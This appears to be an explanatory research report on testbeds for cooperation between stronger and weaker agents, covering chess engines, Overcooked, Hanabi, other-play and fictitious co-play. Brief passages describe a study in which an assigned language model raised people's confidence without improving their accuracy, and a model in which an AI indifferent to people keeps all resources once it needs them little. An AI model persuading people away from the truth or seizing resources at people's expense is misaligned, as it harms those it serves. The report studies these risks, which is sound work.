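# Testbeds for studying cooperation between stronger and weaker agents

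## What a capability gap consists of and why researchers study stand-ins

Chess engines, programs that search for the strongest move in a position, have played better than any human for many years. A club player who copies an engine's recommended move often runs into trouble one turn later, because the move begins a line that the engine calculated many moves deep and the player cannot find the next step. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes this failure and compares engines and people to speakers of dialects that are often not mutually intelligible. The engine's move was the best one for a player of its own strength, but a simpler move would have been better for the club player.

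A capability gap is a lasting difference in what two parties can achieve, predict or understand, within one task or across many, such as the gap between a chess engine and a club player. Either party may be a person, a program or a language model. Much of the interest in such pairs comes from the possibility that people will one day work, trade and bargain with AI systems far more capable than they are at nearly everything. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calls that situation capability asymmetry and asks whether the relationship could stay good for people.

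### Why researchers use stand-ins

An experiment on that case would need a partner who exceeds people across most domains, and today's AI systems do so only in some. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who claims that the company's GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses top human intelligence "in some domains". In other domains people are still stronger, sometimes by a wide margin. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested models on pictures that a viewer has to inspect repeatedly, for instance to follow a tangled rope from one end to the other. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model averaged 10.6%. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code did better, but the best scored only 50.6%.

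Models are uneven at office work too. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports OpenAI's own estimates that in late 2026 its research agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff at METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. So a current model is stronger than the person it works with at some steps of the job and weaker at others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that no current experiment can fully reproduce the superhuman case,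 and that all existing studies, including theirs, use imperfect substitutes.

A stand-in is a pair of agents in which one is stronger in a limited and known way. Researchers place the pair in a testbed, which is a game, task or study design that lets them repeat an interaction and measure it. A chess engine, for example, is better than its partner only at chess, so the experimenter knows what kind of gap is present and can measure its size from game results. The same two partners can also play thousands of games while the experimenter changes one thing at a time, such as the strength of the weaker player.

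A limited gap also means that someone can still check the answer. Carro and colleagues describe a common arrangement called sandwiching, in which a non-expert works with a capable AI system and a human expert provides the reference for scoring both. If the AI system were stronger than every expert, no expert could provide that reference. Sandwiching comes from scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker party can supervise or train a stronger one, while studies of cooperation concern what the two achieve together and how they share the gains.

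An ordinary benchmark is a fixed set of test items, so it cannot replace a testbed. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out that people, institutions and other programs react when the system under test improves or changes its behaviour, while a benchmark does not. They call for testbeds with counterparties that adapt.

### Eight features of a gap

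"Stronger" can mean several things, and a study usually reproduces only some of them. The table below lists eight meanings. This checklist was devised for this report to compare studies, and the literature has no agreed standard.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skill difference | The stronger party achieves more when each acts alone. | From the same position, an engine wins a game that a club player would lose. |
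| Checkability | How far the weaker party can understand and verify the stronger party's choices. | A homeowner can see that the lights work but cannot tell whether the electrician wired them safely. |
| One-sided prediction | The stronger party predicts the weaker better than the reverse. | A poker professional reads a beginner's bets, and the beginner learns nothing from the professional's. |
| Private knowledge | The stronger party holds relevant facts or concepts that the weaker lacks. | A mechanic recognises a worn bearing where the driver hears only a noise. |
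| Influence | The stronger party can persuade or deceive the weaker. | A practised lawyer talks a juror out of a correct belief. |
| Dependence | How much each party needs the other to get what it wants. | Farmers need water from the one landowner with a well, who could manage without them. |
| Conflict of goals | The parties want different things, or the weaker cannot tell whether they do. | An estate agent on commission may prefer a quick sale to a high price, and the seller cannot be sure. |
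| Breadth | The gap covers many domains, and also speed and the number of copies acting at once. | A program that outdid a firm's lawyers, engineers and negotiators, worked far faster and ran in thousands of copies would have a broad advantage. |

These features can occur separately, although they often occur together and are easily treated as one quantity. A pocket calculator is far better at arithmetic than its owner but has no influence at all. A doctor knows things about disease that the patient does not, but still needs the patient to say where and when it hurts. A salesman may persuade a customer who understands the product better than he does.

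Carro and colleagues measured influence separately from any benefit to the weaker party. In one of their experiments, a single language model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued for one of two answers to a question about science or technology. Eighty people exchanged messages with it over three rounds and then chose an answer. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change well within chance. The researchers assigned the model its side, true or false, so the result concerns persuasion and doesn't show how people would do with an adviser that was free to be honest.

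Mohseni's model represents an AI's capability separately from its dependence on people. People and the AI divide one unit of resources, and people get a share *x*. The AI turns each unit it keeps into κ units of whatever it is pursuing, where κ is its capability. It is this productive only if people receive at least *x̄*, the share needed to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Below that share, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of that level, where θ represents its independence from people.

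Take an AI that does not care about people at all. With their help it produces κ(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and does without them, it produces κθ. It gains from the arrangement only when 1 − *x* is greater than θ, and κ has dropped out of the comparison. People, for their part, gain only if their share exceeds *x*ₕ, the point at which they are as well off as they were before AI. A division that benefits both sides therefore exists exactly when

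θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

Suppose people need 30% of the resources to break even and 20% to keep their institutions running. If the AI retains half its productivity without them, giving people any share between 30% and 50% leaves both sides better off, whether the AI's capability is 10 or 10,000. If it retains 80%, no share benefits both. Capability still matters in practice on Mohseni's account, because he assumes that more capable systems will need people less. He states this as an assumption and does not derive it from the model. The model also has separate terms for bargaining power, which covers patience, commitment and speed of action, and for how much the AI cares about people.

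The breadth of a capability gap is the hardest feature to reproduce in a stand-in. Carro and colleagues expect the eventual gap between people and superhuman systems to span reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge together, whereas an experimenter usually creates a gap in only one way, such as by showing a text to one side only. The gap also includes speed. Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can change an AI system in days, while an organisation may need months to make a comparable change of policy, and laws or customs can take years to change.

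### Common-payoff, mixed-motive and zero-sum games

How much a conflict of goals matters in a testbed depends on how the testbed assigns rewards. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same score, so no player can gain at another's expense, and any failure to cooperate comes from poor play or misunderstanding. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the two sides have no reason to cooperate. Mixed-motive games lie in between, because the players gain from cooperating but also compete over the gains.

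A sale is the simplest mixed-motive case. If a buyer would pay up to 100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept anything from 60, a deal creates a surplus of 40, the difference between the two limits. Both want the deal, but they disagree about the price, and each has a reason to misstate their limit. The type of an activity can also depend on how the players are grouped. When a strong and a weak chess player share the white pieces, their game against black is still zero-sum, but the two partners have a common payoff.

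Purely opposed interests are rare among possible games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) considers the smallest interesting class of games, in which two players have two options each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst. In the overwhelming majority of these 144 games, the players have some interest in common. Machine learning research has nonetheless leaned towards conflict. By a rough keyword-based count, around 10–15% of the citations of multi-agent work in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to studies of conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

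*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests why researchers study zero-sum games. These games have a clear winner, are easy to turn into benchmarks, let agents train naturally against increasingly skilled opponents, and are simpler to analyze. The same work describes the common-payoff setting as a step forward but a particularly easy case, since it leaves out the harder problems of cooperation. This limits what a game with a shared score can teach us about powerful AI, because its rules already put the stronger agent on the weaker agent's side.

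### Human models

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and a person plays differently after fifty rounds than at the start. Many researchers therefore replace human partners with a human model, a program trained on records of human play to act as people do. The standard example is the chess program Maia. Its developers trained each version on millions of online games by players of one skill level. Hamade and colleagues mostly use the weakest version, trained on games by players rated about 1100 on the chess site Lichess, roughly the site's 20th percentile.

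Weakening a strong engine is an easier way to get a weak player, but the result may not resemble a person. An engine that looks only a few moves ahead can lose as often as an amateur but make different mistakes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper that introduced Maia, therefore tests programs by move-matching, which measures how often a program, given a position from a real game, chooses the same move as the human player. Win rate does not measure this similarity, which matters to a partner who needs to know which errors to expect.

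Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that current language-model substitutes for human participants probably underrepresent cognitive biases, fatigue, emotional states and the variety of real users. They propose using substitutes for quick rounds of design work and real participants for the final test. A high score with a substitute is therefore evidence about people only to the extent that researchers have checked the substitute against real people.

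### How researchers measure the size of a gap

The most direct way to measure the gap is to compare solo scores, which each party earns by doing the task alone. Carro and colleagues asked participants to answer before hearing any arguments. Participants were right 48% of the time on two-option questions, no better than guessing, which confirms that they lacked the relevant knowledge. The team did not report the stronger model's solo accuracy, so the size of the gap can't be calculated.

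Solo scores also depend on the test conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison on research-engineering tasks in which the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now old, but the comparison still shows that changing the time limit can reverse which side is stronger.

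Where the parties can play against each other, researchers use the win rate. Hamade and colleagues count a draw as half a win and divide by the number of games:

win-share = (wins + draws/2) / games.

Chess ratings predict how two players will score against each other, even if they have never met. Under the Elo system, the usual basis for such ratings, equal ratings predict a score of 50% each, a lead of 200 points predicts about 76% for the stronger player, and a lead of 400 points predicts about 91%. These ratings measure how well someone plays against opponents, so two players with the same rating may still differ a great deal as partners.

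Language models rarely have a natural contest to play, so researchers often rank them by benchmark scores. Carro and colleagues prefer this measure to a gap based on hidden information because it covers many abilities, including persuasion, though they call it limited. A single total can hide differences between abilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight kinds of capability for six systems from Google and OpenAI, and the differences between kinds were substantially larger than those between systems.

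Benchmark results may also carry over poorly to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, as extrapolated from benchmarks, with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own work. The benchmark-based figure is 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. This suggests that a leaderboard gap between two models is a reason to expect a gap on a shared task, but researchers still need to measure it on that task.

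### The testbeds

The studies use several kinds of testbed. In Overcooked, a cooking video game, two players share a kitchen and a score. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own and relies on hints. In the chess experiments, a strong engine and a weak one play the same side. Either they take turns in random order, or the strong engine names the type of piece its partner must move. In all three games, teammates share a payoff, and researchers use them to compare how an agent plays with partners it trained with and with partners it has never met. Diplomacy, a board game for seven players, adds negotiation, alliances and betrayal. Studies of human experts working with novices examine a knowledge gap between two people, with no AI system standing in for either. The most recent studies pair strong language models with weak ones, both on shared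 tasks and as buyers and sellers bargaining over a price.

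## Why a stronger player can be a worse partner

Researchers have built superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker with self-play, in which an agent trains by playing copies of itself. Such an agent has only played opponents with its own skill and habits. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked why these agents still do well against human experts. They suspected that it is because the games are competitive, and that agents trained this way would do badly with people in a game where the players share a score.

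### Perfect opponents and perfect partners

Write J(π, σ) for the average score of a player who follows strategy π while the other player follows σ. In a two-player zero-sum game, a cautious player chooses the strategy with the best worst case, which is worth

v = max over π of min over σ of J(π, σ).

This strategy earns v against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Because v is its minimum score over all possible opponents, an opponent's mistakes can raise the score but never lower it below v.

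Carroll and colleagues draw this as a small tree in which the agent moves left or right and a human then replies. The agent expects a damaging reply if it goes left, so it goes right, where a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points. The human chooses the wrong reply, and the agent gets 7. A player who knew this human's weaknesses might have won even more, but the agent can't score below the 3 points it planned for.

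In a common-payoff game, both players want a high shared score, J. An agent that assumes a perfect partner aims for the highest J that any pair of strategies can reach. No partner can raise the score above that maximum, but an imperfect one can lower it, and the agent's calculation puts no limit on how far. In Carroll and colleagues' second game tree, the agent goes left because the best reply there gives both players 8. The human chooses the other reply, and both get 1, the worst outcome in the tree.

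Whether going left was a mistake depends on how likely the human was to find the correct reply. Suppose going right yields 5 whatever the human does (the 5 is our addition to the example). If the human finds the correct reply with probability p, going left yields 8p + 1(1 − p) on average, which beats 5 only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. An agent trained only with copies of itself acts as though p were 1.

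A strong agent's poor teamwork can go unnoticed if the agent can win on its own. Carroll and colleagues note that mixed teams of people and agents had played well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but suggest that the agents' individual ability may explain this. They therefore built a version of Overcooked that was hard to play well without coordination. In it, agents trained through self-play scored much worse with a human model than with copies of themselves.

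### Self-play and cross-play scores

Two agents can also fail together when neither is weaker than the other. Suppose a designer runs the same training program twice. Run *a* produces a pair of strategies, π₁ᵃ for the first seat and π₂ᵃ for the second, and run *b* produces another pair. The self-play score keeps partners from the same run together, and the cross-play score mixes the runs:

self-play score = J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵃ)

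cross-play score = J(π₁ᵃ, π₂ᵇ), averaged over pairs of different runs.

A large difference between the two scores means each run has settled on its own conventions, which are arbitrary shared rules about what an action means or who does what. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) give the example of robots that must swerve to avoid a collision. Each training run teaches its robots to swerve left or to swerve right. Either rule works perfectly within a run, but robots from different runs crash half the time. In a two-player zero-sum game, such conventions do no harm because all optimal strategies are interchangeable, at least when the opponent also plays optimally.

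Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) turned this into a research problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In zero-shot coordination, agents have to cooperate with an unfamiliar partner without having practiced together or agreed on a strategy. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers who may agree on a general learning method but train their agents separately. They use cross-play, which pairs these separately trained agents, as an easy first test. They reason that agents that cannot play with others trained by the same method are unlikely to manage with people.

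In one Hanabi experiment, where the maximum score was 25, twelve agents from the same self-play method averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. All twelve were about equally good, so a skill difference can't explain the drop. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

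### The lever game and other-play

Hu and colleagues use a much simpler game to explain the problem. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, each gets a reward, which is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they get nothing.

In self-play, an agent always matches its copy, so it learns to pull one of the nine levers worth 1.0 rather than the one worth 0.9. Which of the nine it picks depends on chance during training. Two agents from separate runs therefore match about one time in nine, for a cross-play score of about 0.11. If both had pulled the 0.9 lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

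Other-play is a training method that finds the odd lever. It starts from the game's symmetries, the ways of relabelling the actions and situations that leave the game itself unchanged. Swapping any two of the 1.0 levers changes nothing that matters, while swapping a 1.0 lever with the 0.9 lever changes the payoffs. If Φ is the set of all such relabellings, other-play looks for the strategy pair that maximises

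average over φ in Φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

In practice, the program gives each agent its own randomly relabelled copy of the game in every training episode. An agent that always pulls "lever 3" then averages 1/9, because its partner's lever 3 is usually a different lever. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability q and otherwise picks among the rest, the average score is 0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9, which is highest at q = 1. The agents then score 0.1 less in self-play and about 0.79 more in cross-play.

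Hanabi has a similar symmetry, because the rules treat the five card colours alike. When Hu and colleagues added other-play to their Hanabi method, the cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32 and the self-play score barely changed. The agents also did better with human partners than a self-play agent did. Some private conventions survived, though. One agent used a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that still works when the colours are shuffled.

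Treutlein and colleagues show that other-play can fail even in a tiny game. Two players each choose between two levers, twice, scoring 1 each round if they match and −1 if they don't. They can't tell the levers apart, so they can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. Both rules are equally good under other-play, with an average total of 0.5. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round after matching in the first, and their average total is −0.5. The designers could agree in advance on a way to break the tie, and Treutlein and colleagues prove that this solves the problem as Hu and colleagues had posed it. They still find this solution unsatisfactory, because zero-shot coordination was meant to work without such arbitrary agreements.

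### People choose by salience as well as symmetry

Most people would probably repeat a choice that had just worked, which points to an objection to using other-play to prepare agents for human partners. Other-play assumes that the players share only the rules and payoffs, but people also share a language, a culture and a sense of which option stands out. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York if they had made no arrangement, the most common answer was Grand Central Station. Economists call such an answer a focal point, and they call the quality of standing out salience.

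*Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) describes an experiment in which people who had to name the same integer as a partner tended to say 1. When the task was to name any number, 1 was not the most common answer. So the participants adjusted their choice to the task of matching someone, rather than giving the first number that came to mind.

Now suppose someone paints one of the 1.0 levers red. Other-play ignores such labels, so it still selects the 0.9 lever. If a share s of people pull the red lever and the rest pull the 0.9 lever, a partner earns s on average by pulling red and 0.9(1 − s) by pulling the 0.9 lever. Red is the better choice once s exceeds about 47%.

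People sometimes choose as other-play would. Bardsley and Ule report that in a game with three options worth 10 and one worth 9, people most often chose the 9. Researchers disagree about the reasoning behind such choices. A player might assume that the partner picks at random and choose the best reply, or might use what economists call team reasoning, which means asking "what should we do?" and carrying out their own part of the answer.

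Bardsley and Ule used a game that separates these explanations. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both win that amount, and if they differ, both lose the larger number. Against a random partner, the best choices are 2 and 3, which lose an average of 5.2, while 10 loses an average of 8. Under team reasoning, the best choice is 10, because both players win the most if they both say 10. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning, and the results did not fit the random-partner account, although some participants followed neither pattern. Of two earlier experiments in *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010), one supported team reasoning and the other supported the theory that people anticipate each other's first inclinations.

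Team reasoning resembles other-play, since both look for a rule that works well if everyone follows it. But a designer who wants an agent to anticipate people's inclinations needs evidence about people, which the symmetries of a game do not provide. Hu and colleagues accept this, writing that if one could accurately predict what human partners will do, the problem would reduce to learning the best response to those predictions.

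### When the weaker partner has to continue

A weaker partner may understand exactly what the stronger player intends and still be unable to carry it out. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a strong player and a weak player share one side of a game. The strong player must choose between two lines of play, and then one of the players will finish the game alone.

| Who continues | Chance of winning with line A | Chance of winning with line B |
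|---|---|---|
| The strong player | 90% | 70% |
| The weak player | 40% | 65% |
| Either, by a fair coin | 65% | 67.5% |

Line A is sharp and needs precise follow-up, while line B is simple. A strong player who expects to finish the game should choose A. If a coin decides, B is better for the team, even though it costs the strong player 20 points whenever the coin falls their way. More generally, if the strong player continues with probability p, A is the better choice only when

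20p > 25(1 − p),

that is, when p is above 5/9, or about 56%. The left side is what A gains when the strong player continues, and the right side is what it loses when the weak player does.

An agent trained by self-play chooses A because its training partner was a copy of itself, which would have won from A 90% of the time. The agent lacks what Hamade and colleagues call skill-compatibility, meaning how well a strong agent's choices work when a weaker partner has to continue from them. They test this in chess games where a coin flip before each move decides which teammate plays.

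### Telling the two failures apart

A missed convention and an overrated partner can produce the same low score, but they need different remedies. Agreeing on a rule beforehand would fix the lever game, but it wouldn't help the weak player in line A, who already knows the plan and can't find the moves. The Hanabi agents that misread each other's hints had plenty of skill, and if one had played more simply, the other still wouldn't have known what a colour hint meant.

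Experimenters can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Cross-play between equally strong agents measures how much mismatched conventions hurt performance, because the agents don't differ in skill. To measure the effect of overrating a partner, an experimenter can keep the conventions fixed and vary the partner's strength. Trials with human partners usually change both, because a person is often weaker than the agent and has different habits.

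A weak partner also lowers the best score any teammate could reach, and an experimenter shouldn't blame the strong player for that part of the loss. In the example, the team's chance of winning falls from 90% with two strong players to 65% when a coin decides who continues and the strong player still picks A. The best choice would have given 67.5%, so picking the wrong line accounts for only 2.5 of the 25 percentage points lost. Carroll and colleagues correct for this in Overcooked by comparing each agent with one that trained with the partner used in the test.

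### What changes as the gap widens

Conventions do not depend on a capability gap, so a wider gap need not make them a greater obstacle. However, more capable agents may be able to form more elaborate conventions. Among the Hanabi agents that Hu and colleagues trained with other-play, those with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other training runs. Cross-play scores dropped as the networks became more complex, though this is a small sample from one card game. A much stronger agent might work out its partner's conventions after a few moves and adopt them, but zero-shot coordination by definition allows no time for this.

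How much a team loses by overrating a partner depends on whether the skill gap widens because the weak player gets worse or because the strong player gets better. If the weak player's chance in line A falls from 40% to 20%, A gives the team 55%, and choosing it now loses 12.5 points. If instead the strong player improves until A wins every time they continue, A gives 70% and becomes the right choice for the team. If the strong player could also decide who continues, the shared score would be highest when they never handed over, even though the weaker partner would then contribute nothing.

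In every other case the strong player needs to know what the weak one can do, and knowing only that it is weaker may not be enough. Hamade and colleagues found that chess agents built for a partner of one strength did not always suit a stronger one. Agents built for the human-like program Maia lost when their partner was a weakened conventional engine of about the same strength. Designers of chess agents can learn from records of how people play. A system that far exceeded people across many fields would have to predict how they would cope with plans unlike any they had been asked to continue before, with few records to learn from.

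## Experiments with people in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues simplified the commercial game Overcooked so that two cooks share a small grid of floor and counters. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving point. Each soup earns the pair 20 points, and they try to deliver as many as possible before time runs out. At every step a cook can move one square, stay still or interact with whatever is in front of them, for instance by putting an onion on a counter. A cook can carry only one item at a time. The two can't stand on the same square, so they easily block each other.

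The game has become a standard test of cooperation with unfamiliar partners. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report that over 700 papers use it to study zero-shot coordination. Most experiments with people have used some or all of the five kitchen layouts that Carroll and colleagues designed.

| Layout | What it demands |
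|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Both cooks work in one tiny room and have to keep out of each other's way. |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook has a separate room with everything needed for soup. One is better placed to fill the pots and the other to deliver. |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks walk round a loop. They collide unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise. |
| Forced Coordination | One cook has the onions and dishes, and the other has the pots and the serving point. Neither can deliver a soup alone. |
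| Counter Circuit | Each cook can make soup alone by walking round a long loop, but passing onions across the central counter is faster. |

### Agents trained with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout. They divided the recordings in half and trained a human model on each half. They used one model as a training partner and the other to represent an unfamiliar person during tests. The researchers then compared a self-play agent, an agent from a group of three that trained with one another (population-based training), and a human-aware agent that trained with the first human model.

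Carroll and colleagues report that agents trained only with a competent human model usually never learned to play well and left their partner to earn the points. A shared score gives an agent no extra reward for doing its share. The team therefore first trained the human-aware agent with a copy of itself, then gradually replaced the copy with the human model. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, because an idle agent there scores nothing.

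The team recruited 60 people through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent. People scored significantly more with the human-aware agent than with either of the others. It did best in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In some layouts, a person paired with this agent also outscored two people playing together.

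The lead over self-play depends on which games are included. The researchers excluded 41 games, and in many of these the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. With the uncooperative games included, the lead just missed statistical significance (p = .06).

The self-play agents had learned one fixed way of using each kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, so an agent would stand waiting for a soup from that pot while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they usually moved in one direction and kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until the person stepped aside. People learned these habits during the game and worked around them. This probably raised the self-play agents' scores, which did not record that the person had done much of the adapting.

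Carroll and colleagues thought their agent's advantage came from the human recordings, but they allowed that an agent trained in a wide enough range of situations might gain most of that advantage without human data.

### Fictitious co-play and deliberately weak partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind tested a version of that idea in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). Their method, fictitious co-play, replaces human recordings with a varied set of artificial partners, some of them deliberately bad at the game. It has four steps:

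1. The researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents start from different random settings, so they can settle on different conventions, such as which way to walk round the ring.
2. During each run, the researchers save copies of the agent at regular intervals. These copies are called checkpoints.
3. They keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained agent, which acts at random, the one that scores about half as much as the finished agent, and the finished agent itself. This gives 96 partners.
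4. They freeze the partners, so that none of them learns any more, and train a new agent with a partner drawn at random for each game.

If J is the shared score and σᵢₖ is checkpoint k from run i, the new agent looks for the strategy π that maximises

average over i and k of J(π, σᵢₖ),

whereas a self-play agent maximises J(π, π).

The early checkpoints require no extra training, because every agent passes through those stages anyway, but they change what the new agent can rely on. If it leaves a tomato on a counter (this version of the game uses tomatoes), a fully trained partner may put it in the pot. An untrained partner almost certainly won't, so the agent scores more by doing the job itself. The agent isn't told how skilled its partner is. It receives its view of the kitchen and its own last action and reward, and it has to infer the partner's ability from what the partner does, using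 its memory of recent play.

To measure how much the weak partners mattered, Strouse and colleagues trained another version only with partners that had finished training. The table gives the average number of soups per 540-step game across the five layouts.

| Partner in the test | Trained with weak and strong partners | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
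| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Practice with weak partners more than doubled the score with the human model, which neither version had trained with. The gain with untrained agents is less surprising, because the full version had trained with very similar ones. Half-trained agents also make different mistakes from human beginners, so the results with people matter more.

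Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online for that test. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each layout, with partners trained by different methods. Players earned ten cents for every soup, and the average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 67 soups per person, or between three and four a game.

People delivered significantly more soups with the fictitious co-play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population play (32 agents training together) or with a human model. They also delivered more with it than with the version that had trained only with fully trained partners. After every second game, the players said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured the fictitious co-play agent over each alternative, although the evidence was weak for the comparison with the human-model agent (p = .047).

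People liked the human-model agent better than the population-play agent, although teams with either agent delivered similar numbers of soups. One player, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred partners that would accept the player's tomatoes and plates, and found it difficult when a partner worked independently.

### Unfamiliar kitchens as well as unfamiliar partners

Fictitious co-play varies an agent's partners but keeps the same kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) instead varies the kitchens and trains a single agent with a copy of itself. Its program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens in which it is possible to make soup. In one fixed kitchen, an agent can score well by learning a routine such as walking to a particular square and pressing a button. That routine fails when the pots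 move, so an agent trained across many kitchens has to learn how onions, pots and dishes relate to one another.

The researchers recruited 80 people, 40 for Coordination Ring and 40 for Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent had never trained in either layout, but people scored higher with it than with fictitious co-play agents that had. They scored highest with E3T agents, which had also trained in the test layouts. E3T makes the training partner partly random and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.

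People nonetheless rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptable and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that its readiness to adapt may have lowered its score when the person played poorly. An agent that steps aside for a slow partner, or goes along with an inefficient plan, can be pleasant to work with but deliver fewer soups.

Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained a set of partners across generated kitchens, saved checkpoints from early, middle and late in training, and then trained a new agent with those partners in changing kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried something similar by adding E3T's random partner to their own method, but the average score on the original layouts in tests between agents fell from 131 to 28. Zhang and colleagues also had their agent predict what the kitchen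 would look like one step later. Since this depends partly on the partner's next move, the agent has to keep track of the partner. They found that the agent's internal state came to reflect how skilled the partner was.

In the trial, 73 people played a 200-step game with each of six kinds of agent, in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including fictitious co-play and the cross-environment agent. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in their way. The trial did not include E3T, so it doesn't show which method scores highest with people.

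Most of these trials ask each person to play with many agents, which stops a few unusually good players from inflating one method's scores. In *CooT* (2025), which tests a way of adapting to a partner during play, each participant played seven agents in each of three layouts, for 21 scored games after a warm-up. People get better at the game over a session that long. Researchers usually randomise the order of the agents so that no method benefits from this improvement, but the skill difference between person and agent still changes from the first game to the last.

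### How a high score can hide an agent that works alone

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, argue that a team can score well while its members hardly cooperate, and they propose a measure that does not depend on the score. It describes each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before a cook can take it, and by its effects. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the earlier one makes possible the later one. If cook j acts at time t and cook i acts k steps later, the condition is

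add(aⱼ at time t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ at time t + k),

where add(a) is the set of facts that action a makes true and pre(a) is the set of facts it requires. Putting an onion on the counter makes "onion on counter" true, for example, and the other cook needs that fact to pick the onion up.

Such a pair of actions counts as constructive interdependence if it also meets two conditions. First, the object has to contribute to the team's goal, as an onion does when it ends up in a soup. Second, the giver must not get the object back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state earlier. For example, passing an onion is not constructive if the second cook puts it back and the first picks it up again.

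In Counter Circuit, a team that delivers four soups earns 80 points however the two players divide the work. The agent might deliver all four alone and never pick up the onions the person leaves on the counter, the two might pass onions to each other, or the person might do all the work while the agent stays idle.

Biswas and colleagues tested fictitious co-play and three later methods, MEP, HSP and COLE, which also train an agent with a varied set of partners. They first paired each agent with a simple program that kept putting onions on the central counter in Counter Circuit, so the agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. The fictitious co-play and HSP agents ignored every onion, and their teams scored nothing. COLE's team scored 36 points and MEP's scored 43, but the agents ignored 89% and 76% of the onions, respectively.

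The researchers then recruited 36 university students. Five took part in a pilot and the other 31 in the main study. The averages below are listed separately for Counter Circuit (CC), where cooks can work alone, and Forced Coordination (FC), where they can't.

| Agent | Score, CC | Constructive handovers, CC | Human offers ignored, CC | Score, FC | Constructive handovers, FC | Human offers ignored, FC |
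|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

COLE's 76 points in Counter Circuit equal nearly four soups, which needed about eleven onions and four dishes. But there were fewer than two constructive handovers, so the person and the agent mostly cooked separately. Across all the teams, score and constructive handovers were only weakly correlated in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19) but strongly correlated in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81).

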